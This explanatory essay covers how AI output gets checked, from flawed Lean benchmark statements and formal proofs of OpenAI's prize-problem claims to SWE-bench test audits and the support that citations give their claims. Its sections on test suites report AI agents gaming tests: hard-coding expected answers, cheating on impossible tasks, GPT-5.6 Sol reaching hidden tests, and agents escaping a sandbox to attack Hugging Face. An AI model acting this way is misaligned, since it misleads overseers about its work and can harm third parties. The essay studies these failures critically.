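A mistake in the assumptions can make a problem even easier. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe one in an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems in Lean. The problem concerns an endless repeating word made of the letters a and b, whose smallest period is N. To express "smallest", the formal version required that no number below N be a period. But 0 is below N, and every word has period 0, since shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged. No word could therefore meet the assumptions. Contradictory assumptions imply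 everything, so a prover could solve this Olympiad-level problem without any reasoning about words. The maintainers have since corrected it.

### Defective statements in benchmarks

The CombiBench problem came from an audit of five sets of Lean problems used to measure AI provers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of these sets, with about 10,300 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases a machine could certify that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample. Half of these cases were uses of unproved axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench.

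These numbers don't give an error rate. The 13 versions overlap heavily (seven of them are versions of one benchmark, miniF2F), and many of the uncertified warnings are harmless. But the audit gives a good idea of the ways in which a statement can go wrong:

| Mistake | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | A problem about 997 points in a plane doesn't require the points to be different | False statement |
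| Missing part | An Olympiad problem asks for an inequality and for the cases of equality, but the Lean version has only the inequality | Easier problem |
| Contradictory assumptions | The smallest period of a word | Trivial problem |
| Mistake in the source | The informal problem swaps two variables in a formula | Wrong before translation |

Other mistakes come from Lean's conventions. Its library gives functions a value even where mathematicians leave them undefined, so dividing by 0 gives 0. Subtraction of whole numbers stops at 0, so 5 − 7 is also 0. One problem in the FormalMath benchmark compares two sets, where a and b can be any positive whole numbers:

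M = all numbers of the form a² + 1

N = all numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5

M is {2, 5, 10, 17, …} and N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …}, so N contains everything in M. But the Lean version uses whole-number subtraction, which replaces negative results with 0. For b = 2, it computes 4 − 8 as 0 and adds 5, which gives 5 instead of 1. N then becomes {5, 10, 17, …}, which doesn't contain 2. The Lean statement is therefore false, so no prover can prove it.

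To find such cases, the researchers wrote programs that look for risky operations. One, for instance, tries to prove that the divisor in a division can't be 0, and issues a warning if it fails. Others search for counterexamples or contradictory assumptions. None of them can check whether a statement captures the intended problem, so the researchers also had language models compare the informal and formal versions of 92 problems. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known errors, but about three-quarters of its warnings were false alarms. Newer models may be more precise.

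Defective statements can raise or lower a prover's score. The researchers corrected 20 statements they had shown to be defective. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Statements that are weaker than intended raise the score, because the prover gets credit for solving an easier problem.

### Easier versions of open problems

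An AI can also prove an easier version of an open problem by accident. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved a version of Problem 124 in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, without human help. That version was weaker than the one Erdős had intended, but nobody had noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

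The researchers take this as a sign that provers can help detect bad statements. Provers can help when the proof is so short that an expert becomes suspicious. If the weaker version had still needed a hundred pages, the mistake might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Sometimes the formal statement matches the official problem but not the question that interests people most. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that it had solved one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. The problem is whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that OpenAI's system solved the forced version, in which an outside force drives the fluid's speed to infinity. The official problem accepts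 any of four results, two of which allow such a force, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI. But the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符* reports that mathematicians disagree about how much this matters, because the result leaves open whether a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. A reader who learns only that Lean has confirmed "the solution of Navier–Stokes" may think that question is settled.

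OpenAI's next claim about a prize problem led to a dispute over the problem's official wording. In October the company announced that its model had proved one part of the problem, that Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying particle physics, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decided what to do with it. The physicists later released the Lean code. A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objected that the official description excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" unless the author also establishes further properties of the theory, and that OpenAI had proved only this weak kind. Roughly, a compactness argument shows that a series of approximations has some limit without showing that the limit has the required properties. The post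 is openly hostile to OpenAI, which is a reason to be cautious about its conclusion. But Lean can't settle the dispute, because someone has to compare the formal theorem with the official description.

### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result as a 166-page paper together with a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean proof does not formalize the paper's argument, so Lean has not checked the paper.

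They first give a simple example of how this can happen. The following is true for every x ≥ −1:

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0

They wrote a bad proof of it that relied on the false claim that the left side equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the left side is 1. They then gave ChatGPT the proof and asked it to write the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a proof that Lean accepted, but it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who took Lean's acceptance as a check on the original proof would have been mistaken.

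The team then compared particular steps of OpenAI's paper with the closest Lean theorems. Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns a function F and a second function, N⁻¹F, which one obtains from F by undoing a kind of differentiation. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest size that G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The two versions, with constants C and K that depend on m, are:

paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

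Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The Lean bound is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative of F. Both arguments break F into waves and add up their contributions. The bounds differ because the terms shrink with the third power of the frequency in the paper and with the fourth in the Lean proof. Both sums are finite, so both arguments may be correct, but Lean has checked only the argument for the weaker bound.

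The other example differs more. To show that two solutions of the equations must be the same, the paper bounds a pressure term using only the size of the difference between their velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place. Neither bound is easy to turn into the other, and their proofs use different inequalities.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, but argue that it needs the same peer review as any other. Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, Hindustan Times reports. A formal proof doesn't have to follow a particular paper, and this one reaches its conclusion with the weaker bounds. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*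 reports that the team noticed the mismatch only after two weeks of detailed checking, and that OpenAI has confirmed it.

The evidence for a mismatch is strong, since anyone can compare the two bounds, but there is less evidence about how far it extends. The team worked through two examples by hand with help from GPT-6 Astra, which they told that they suspected discrepancies and asked to look for them. They also predict substantial mismatches in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, but they have only looked at it briefly.

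Their explanation of the cause is convincing. An AI that translates a proof into Lean typically revises its attempt until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the attempt proves the theorem, but nothing compares the attempt with the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the AI can get a proof accepted only by replacing that argument with a different one.

They also prove that no program can always translate mathematics faithfully, even if it can solve the halting problem, the standard example of a problem that computers can't solve. In their example, a textbook defines n as the smallest number for which a certain equation has no solution, then states a simple identity about 1/(n + 1). If the equation has a solution for every number, n doesn't exist and the statement is meaningless. But the relevant Lean function returns 0 when no such number exists, so Lean would still accept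 a translation. The result rules out a program that works in every possible case, but people can still compare one paper with one Lean proof, as the team did.

Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the paper, but a mathematician who uses the paper's Lemma 8.6 in her own work relies on a bound that Lean never checked. In September, Science News quoted the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink as doubting that any person had completely verified the proof. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. The paper is hard to read, but it is still the version people will try to learn from.

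OpenAI's understanding of the paper may be incomplete too. IT之家 reports that several groups of experts told Scientific American that the proof doesn't follow the earlier approach by two Spanish mathematicians that people had linked it to.

### Proved programs on real machines

A proof about a program relies on assumptions about everything around it. Kiran Gopinathan tested what this means in practice in April 2026, and describes the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. His subject was lean-zip, the AI-written compression program. One of its main theorems is that, for any data smaller than a gigabyte,

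decompress(compress(data)) = data

Gopinathan removed the program's proofs and documentation to hide the fact that the code had been verified, then had Claude attack the program. Claude ran it about 105 million times on strange inputs over 19 hours and found two faults, both outside the proved code.

One was in the part that opens ZIP archives, for which nobody had stated or proved any property. A ZIP file records the size of its contents. Lean-zip used that figure without comparing it to the size of the file, so a 156-byte file with a recorded content size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The theorem above couldn't have ruled this out, because it covers only files that lean-zip's compressor produced, and an attacker can make a file without that compressor.

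The other fault was in Lean's runtime. When a program requests space for an array, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records and stores the total as a 64-bit number. If the program requests 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the total is too large to store and wraps round to 23. The runtime then sets aside only 23 bytes, and the program may write far past the end of them. Attackers often use such errors to take control of a program. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 until then.

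In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues found a similar pattern in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep data consistent across several computers and have machine-checked proofs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* reports 16 bugs, none of them in the proved protocols. Eleven were in the unproved code that connects the systems to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Chapar, for example, could return inconsistent data if the network delivered the same message twice, as networks sometimes do. Most of the bugs were where proved and unproved code met, so knowing which parts are unproved helps testers decide where to look.

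One remedy is to extend the proof down to the machine. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) does this for xv6, a small teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of code. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, which AI agents helped write in 102 days. The theorem is about the bytes of the compiled system, so users don't need to trust the compiler. It implies, for instance, that if someone types "echo hello world", the system can only print "hello world" or one of a list of error messages, even if several processors are running at once and the power fails.

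While working on the proof, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would crash it. They also found one in the official formal description of the RISC-V processor and one in the tool that translates that description into Lean. Even a proof this thorough assumes that the description matches the hardware, so an unnoticed mistake in the description could make the theorem false of a real computer even though it is true of the description.

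The theorem limits what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a machine that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that one can run xv6 in an emulator and see that it responds. This shows that the system produces output, but not that the model allows for everything a real processor might do. The model also assumes that memory operations happen in a restricted range of orders, and the theorem doesn't cover a processor that reorders them more freely. The theorem also doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another.

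### Reading and testing a specification

The best defence of formal checking is that a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, while Anthropic's recent formal proof of it took 13 million lines, according to Bastounis and colleagues. A person can't read the whole proof, but she can study the statement closely and insist on definitions that many others have used. If Mathlib's definition of a prime number were wrong, somebody would probably have noticed when a familiar theorem about primes turned out to be false.

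She can also test the statement, much as a programmer tests code:

- She can look for one example that meets all the assumptions. Nobody could have found a word that met those of the CombiBench problem.
- She can try to disprove the statement in simple cases. If all 997 points in the plane problem are in the same place, the claim fails immediately.
- She can ask whether something useless would satisfy it. Two programs that return their input unchanged would satisfy lean-zip's theorem about compressing and decompressing, so that theorem alone doesn't guarantee that the files get any smaller.
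- She can ask an AI to prove it and be suspicious if the proof is too easy, as happened by accident with Problem 124.
- Two people can write the statement separately and try to prove that their versions are equivalent. A kernel can check this proof too. With the two versions of the twin prime conjecture, they would get stuck, because one is easy to prove and so showing that they are equivalent would be as hard as proving the conjecture itself.

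These tests catch many mistakes, but people still have to judge the results, and experts can misjudge a statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite as defective a formal theorem about vector spaces that omits the textbook's condition that the space be finite-dimensional. They write that the theorem fails without this condition, but it holds for all vector spaces given the axiom of choice, which is among Lean's standard axioms. The formal version is therefore true and more general than the textbook's.

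A long specification is much harder to check by reading. The line about "echo hello world" is easy to understand, but its meaning depends on a formal description of a whole computer, including its processors, memory and disk. In Philipp's project, reviewers repeatedly found serious mistakes in one specification after it had passed every test.

New definitions are also hard to check, because there are few known cases to test them on and no record of earlier use. Many people can check a definition of prime numbers, but only a few specialists can say whether a formal definition of a quantum field theory is the right one. If the Yang–Mills dispute is about what "exists" should mean, reusing Mathlib's definitions won't resolve it.

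The risk is greatest when an AI writes both the statement and the proof, because it can then succeed by making the statement easier to prove. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, in about 500,000 lines. Bastounis and colleagues quote responses from a Lean forum. Jack McCarthy looked at one book, in which Meta's paper claimed AI had formalised 56% of the target statements, and couldn't find a single formalised statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the book on algebraic geometry and reported that the AI had proved only what was already in Mathlib. These are readers' comments rather than a systematic audit, but they are specific and damaging. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but mostly by using other AIs.

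A user can avoid this by writing the statement herself before the AI starts, as comparator's challenge file requires. That is practical for a famous conjecture or a program whose purpose she already knows, but not for 26 textbooks, where writing the statements is most of the work she wanted the AI to do, or for a theorem the AI thought of itself.

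## What passing a test suite shows

Most AI-written code comes with no proof that it is correct. People check it with tests, each of which specifies what the program should do for one input. Tests are much easier to write than a specification that covers every input, but they cover only the inputs someone tried.

Suppose a user asks an AI for a function that tells her whether a year is a leap year, and it writes this:

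```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The function divides the year by 4 and returns True if there is no remainder. The user's harness runs three tests:

| Input | Expected | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | False | False |
| 2024 | True | True |
| 2000 | True | True |

All three tests pass, but the function is wrong. It returns True for 1900, which was not a leap year, because the last year of a century is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The test for 2000 also checks the last year of a century, but it misses the error because 2000 is divisible by 400, so the simple rule gives the right answer.

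A harness can also reject a correct program. Suppose the AI gets the rule right but names its function `leap_year`. The harness looks for `is_leap`, doesn't find it and reports a failure. If the user never asked for a particular name, this is a false rejection.

Harnesses for larger programs work in much the same way. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, consists of problems that people reported in open-source Python projects and have since fixed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure:

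1. The AI gets the report of the problem and the project's code from before the fix. It doesn't get the tests.
2. It returns a *patch*, a set of changes to the code.
3. The harness applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. One group failed before the human fix and should now pass. The other passed before and should still pass, in case the patch has broken something else.
4. The harness accepts the patch only if every test passes.

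The projects' developers wrote most of these tests to check their own fixes, not to recognise every other correct fix or catch every wrong one.

### One proof and many tests

Kang and Kim point out that no finite list of passed tests can establish that a program never misbehaves, because that claim is about every input. They cite the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1970 remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. One input that triggers a fault is enough to show that a program has one, just as producing a proof is enough to show that a theorem has one.

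The main example is a breach in July 2026. OpenAI was running agents in a sandbox that it had tested and validated. The agents combined several unknown vulnerabilities, got out, and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The sandbox tests may all have been correct, but they hadn't covered the route the agents took.

The exception is a test suite that covers every possible input. If the leap-year function only has to work for the years 1 to 9999, a computer can try them all, and that amounts to a proof. This soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years.

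A proof can cover all the inputs without trying them one by one. The usual method is to find an *invariant*, a property that is true at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out the bad outcome. For example, a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at each step is always even, because 0 is even and adding 2 to an even number gives an even number. Since 7 is odd, the counter will never display it, which no number of test runs could show. Kang and Kim use the halting problem to show that no single procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones, but their result doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe.

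### What random tests can establish

A user may only need to know that a program rarely fails, not that it never does. Tests can help show this if they are a random sample of the inputs she will really use.

Let f be the program's failure rate, the share of those inputs on which it goes wrong. It passes n independent random tests with probability

(1 − f)ⁿ

The leap-year function is wrong for 3 years in every 400, so f is 0.75% if all years are equally likely. A test of three random years would miss the fault about 98% of the time, and a test of 300 would miss it about 10% of the time.

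We can also work backwards from the result. Setting the probability to 5% and solving for f gives approximately

f = 3/n

A program with a failure rate above 3/n has less than a 5% chance of passing all n tests. After 300 passes, the user can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To be as confident that it is below one in a million, she would need three million passes.

This is a good answer to Dijkstra for many purposes, but it depends on where the tests come from. The fault in the leap-year function will never affect someone who processes payroll dates, but it will often affect someone who studies nineteenth-century records. If an attacker chooses the inputs, a tiny failure rate gives little protection. Kang and Kim object to treating an assumption about how data arise as if it were an axiom. Whether next year's inputs will resemble this year's is an empirical question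 that can't be settled by calculation.

The bound also requires that the program does not depend on the tests. If an AI can see the tests and revise its code until they pass, (1 − f)ⁿ is no longer the chance of passing. A program that stores the n expected answers is certain to pass, whatever it does on other inputs.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found a program much like this. They gave coding agents 30 large tasks, each with visible tests for single features and hidden tests that combined the features. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it can join two tables and group results, while a hidden test requires both at once. One agent, asked to write a C compiler, produced a program that looked up stored answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler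 that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software chose the program with the stored answers because it ranked candidates by their score on the visible tests.

The tasks had 59 visible tests on average. If those tests had been drawn at random from real use, passing all of them would have put the failure rate below about 5%. Anthropic's agent Claude Code passed nearly all the visible tests, but its pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower.

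Zhao and colleagues call this gap a measure of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a metric without achieving its purpose. The term is a little misleading here, because deliberate exploits were rare, and a more common failure was that features worked separately but not together. The hidden tests are also harder, so a mediocre program would show a gap even if the agent hadn't cheated. The gap is good evidence that visible tests overstate how well a program works, but much weaker evidence of cheating.

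### Audits of two benchmarks

In 2024, OpenAI selected 500 SWE-bench problems to form SWE-bench Verified, which was supposed to have reliable tests. Three engineers had reviewed each of the 1,699 candidates. In February 2026, OpenAI reported a new audit of 138 of the 500 problems, in which at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138.

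Most of these flaws cause false rejections. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. For example, one human fix had resolved three separate issues, and the AI was given the description of only one but had to pass the tests for all three.

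OpenAI audited only problems that its model o3 often failed, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. The flawed problems it found are about 16% of the full 500, and the 362 it didn't audit may contain more. Choosing problems this way also made false rejections much easier to find than false acceptances, since models tend to pass problems whose tests are too lenient.

OpenAI also found signs that models had seen the answers in training. For some tasks, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the later software release that introduced it. In such a case the harness may be right to accept the patch, but the pass doesn't show how the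 model would handle a problem whose solution isn't already public. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. Both groups looked only at 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they would have missed any broken tasks that the filter didn't flag.

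This audit found both kinds of error. Overly strict tests and descriptions that omit requirements cause false rejections, while tests that cover too little of the requested feature cause false acceptances. The agents named poor coverage as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks and the engineers named it in 9.4%, so the two groups disagreed about how often the tests accepted bad code.

The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least about 10% of the benchmark. It could have done so because the tests were too lenient, it guessed an unstated requirement, or it had access to the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding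 that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

### Accepted patches that were wrong

Measuring false acceptances requires examining the patches that passed. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, did this for three AI tools on SWE-bench Verified. The harness ran only the test files that the developers had changed in their fix. When the researchers ran all the projects' tests, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed.

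They then used a language model to write tests that would give different results for an accepted patch and the human fix, and found such a test for 29.6% of the accepted patches. For example, a geometry library reported an error about imaginary coordinates when there were none. One AI patch stopped the error by switching off the check in the mode where the error occurred, so the library then accepted coordinates that really were imaginary.

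A patch can differ from the human fix and still be correct. The researchers inspected 77 of the patches that differed and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but couldn't decide about the other 51. From this they estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong. The true share could be considerably higher, because the estimate counts only the patches they were sure were wrong.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches as if deciding whether to add them to the project. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch. Even after adjusting for inconsistency among the reviewers, METR found that they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests.

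The maintainers rejected some patches that had passed the tests because they failed to fix the problem or broke other code. They rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to check, so a rejected patch didn't always give wrong results. The AI systems also had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

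METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only one problem. This can be consistent with OpenAI's much higher figure, because a patch that fails a flawed test may also be wrong. METR also looked at far fewer cases and did not limit its review to problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed.

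### When a model satisfies the scorer

If a test requires something that isn't in the task description, a model that solves the task correctly will fail the test. It can then guess the missing requirement, report the conflict, or find a way to pass without doing what the user asked.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created this conflict on purpose by changing the tests of existing problems to contradict the instructions. They told the models that the instructions took priority, so any pass meant that the model had broken the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the problems in one altered version of SWE-bench and 54% in another, but only 2.9% in an altered set of shorter programming puzzles.

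Small changes greatly reduced GPT-5's cheating. On another version of the puzzles, stricter wording reduced its rate from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench version where it had cheated 54% of the time, letting it stop and ask for human help reduced the rate to 9%. The same option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. These rates are for impossible tasks, so they don't measure how often the models cheat when an honest solution exists.

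Other measurements from 2026 vary just as much. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the share of attempts with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) used text games with planted loopholes and found that a model's cheating rate in one setting did not predict its rate in another. A low rate on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave well on other tests.

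It isn't clear whether better models do this less. On *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. On *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps between visible and hidden tests for stronger models. Both results can be true, because the gap on *SpecBench* comes mostly from unfinished or badly connected features, which stronger models leave less often, while a pass on *ImpossibleBench* always means the model went against its instructions.

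METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much this behaviour can distort a measurement. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task forbids. According to METR (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The result depended on what METR did with those attempts:

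| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

A harness that checked only the final score would have produced the last row. METR's standard practice is to use the first row, but that could be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. In January, METR (2026) listed 228 tasks in the suite, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more.

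METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of what the model can do. It concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models. Some of those benchmark scores came from OpenAI, which also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

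All these figures include only detected cheating. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was easy to see. METR would worry more about a future model that seemed to misbehave much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

### Better tests and what they rely on

The simplest way to keep models from cheating on tests is to hide the tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, this reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the ordinary problems. Letting the models read the tests but not change them prevented some of the cheating and preserved more of their performance on the ordinary problems.

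Hidden tests can restore the 3/n bound if they are random samples of real use. The user can reuse them a limited number of times if the AI learns only that an attempt failed. If the AI gets up to 100 attempts, the bound rises from 3/n to about 7.6/n, because the chance that some bad program passes is at most 100 times the chance that a single one does. If the AI also learns which tests failed and why, it can fit its code to them, and this bound no longer applies. The user also has to trust that the tests stay hidden. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests in at least one task.

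It also helps if someone else writes the tests. An AI that treats every fourth year as a leap year may write the wrong function and then a test that expects 1900 to be a leap year. A separate author is less likely to make the same mistake, but the user then depends on that author's reading of the task. The audits of SWE-bench found many tests that reflected one developer's solution instead of the problem description.

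A computer can generate far more test inputs than a person would think of, but each test also needs a correct output to compare against. Wang and colleagues took these outputs from the human fix. Their method found differences in 56 of 133 patches on which two existing test generators found none. It relies on the human fix being right, and people still had to decide which differences were mistakes. They can add the useful tests to the suite to catch the same mistakes in later patches.

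More tests don't always produce better code. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap between visible and hidden test results fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler task. The extra tests helped where the agent could do the work but hadn't been shown that it was needed. The hidden tests are also finite, so even a gap of zero wouldn't prove that a program was correct.

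People can review a random sample of the accepted work, which may reveal faults that the tests don't cover. If a reviewer finds nothing wrong in m programs, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3/m on the share of programs that are faulty. This assumes that she notices every fault. If she notices only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/m. Her objections may also be matters of taste. METR gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only about 68% of them.

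Finally, someone can prove the properties that matter most and test the rest. For a payment system, she might prove that no transfer creates or destroys money, and test the layout of the receipts. The proof covers every input, so an AI can't pass by fitting its code to examples. But she has to choose the right property, and she still relies on the proof checker, the logic and the mathematical model of the system. Kang and Kim point out that a proof about the July sandbox could have been valid without preventing the escape. Its testers had treated one component as a way to fetch software packages, and a proof based on the same description would have left out the other requests the real component could make.

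## Whether a retrieved source supports the claim

When no proof or test can settle a factual question, an AI can link to the pages it found, so that readers can check the answer without relying on the AI's word or another model's verdict. This only works if each page supports the sentence that cites it, and readers still have to decide whether to trust those pages.

### From the index to the citation

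Suppose someone asks an AI why people think spinach is rich in iron. A typical retrieval pipeline answers in about six steps, and each can go wrong.

1. *Index.* Before anyone asks anything, the system copies web pages, splits them into passages and stores these in a searchable form. The page with the answer has to be in the index, and the copy has to be current. Some publishers block AI companies. IPPR's *Revealed*, a press release from a British think tank, reports that the BBC was missing from ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers about the news, partly for this reason.
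2. *Query.* A model turns the question into search terms. These shouldn't assume an answer. A search for "spinach decimal point mistake" will mostly find pages that repeat one particular story.
3. *Ranking.* The system scores each passage for relevance. One common method represents the query and the passage as lists of numbers, q and d, and computes

   similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

A similarity score near 1 means that two texts are about the same thing, so a passage that tells the decimal point story and a passage that debunks it can score equally well. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) distinguishes topic from support in legal citations, where a case on the right topic may not support the argument. The model gets only the few passages with the best scores, and these must include any qualification that matters, which may be in the next paragraph of the page. The model then writes an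 answer from the passages and from what it retained in training, and it must report the passages accurately. The system attaches links to sentences, either as the model writes or afterwards, by looking for pages that match. Each link must lead to a page that supports that particular sentence.

If each step goes right 95% of the time and the failures are independent, all six go right only about 74% of the time.

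### One answer and four questions

Suppose the AI gives this answer:

> A hundred grams of boiled spinach contains about 3.6 milligrams of iron. Spinach owes its reputation to nineteenth-century chemists who misplaced a decimal point, which made its iron content look ten times too high.

The first sentence links to the US Department of Agriculture's entry for raw spinach. The second links to a 1981 *British Medical Journal* article by the physician Terence Hamblin. A reader can ask four questions about each citation.

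*Does the source exist?* Both do.

The entry for raw spinach gives 2.7 milligrams of iron, so it doesn't support a figure of 3.6 for boiled spinach. Hamblin's article does tell the story about the decimal point.

The figure of 3.6 can't have come from the cited entry. It may have come from the model's training data or from another page. Nobody can tell from the answer whether the model used Hamblin's article, because so many people have repeated the story that it was probably in the training data too.

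The claim's first sentence is true, since the department's separate entry for boiled spinach gives 3.6 milligrams. The second is probably false. Hamblin cited no source for the story, and when the criminologist Mike Sutton looked for one in 2010, he found no evidence that any chemist had made the mistake.

A reader who accepted only what the citations supported would therefore reject the true sentence and believe the false one. Most published studies measure whether the cited source supports the claim, so they don't show how often AI answers are true.

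### How often citations support their sentences

In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people grade answers from four early AI search engines: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The answers that seemed most fluent and useful tended to have worse citations.

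Those systems are long out of date, but recent results still vary widely. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, collected 7,583 of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results, and split them into 98,020 claims. A language model then compared each claim with the cited pages. It found that 11.0% lacked support: 7.0% were on none of the pages, 2.7% contradicted a page, and on 1.4% the pages disagreed. Human annotators agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they checked. The researchers couldn't read social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the 11.0% would fall to about 5.3%.

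Cited sources support the claims less often in longer reports. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents, which search many times and then write a report. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. This rate fell when models could search more. Raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150 lowered it from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

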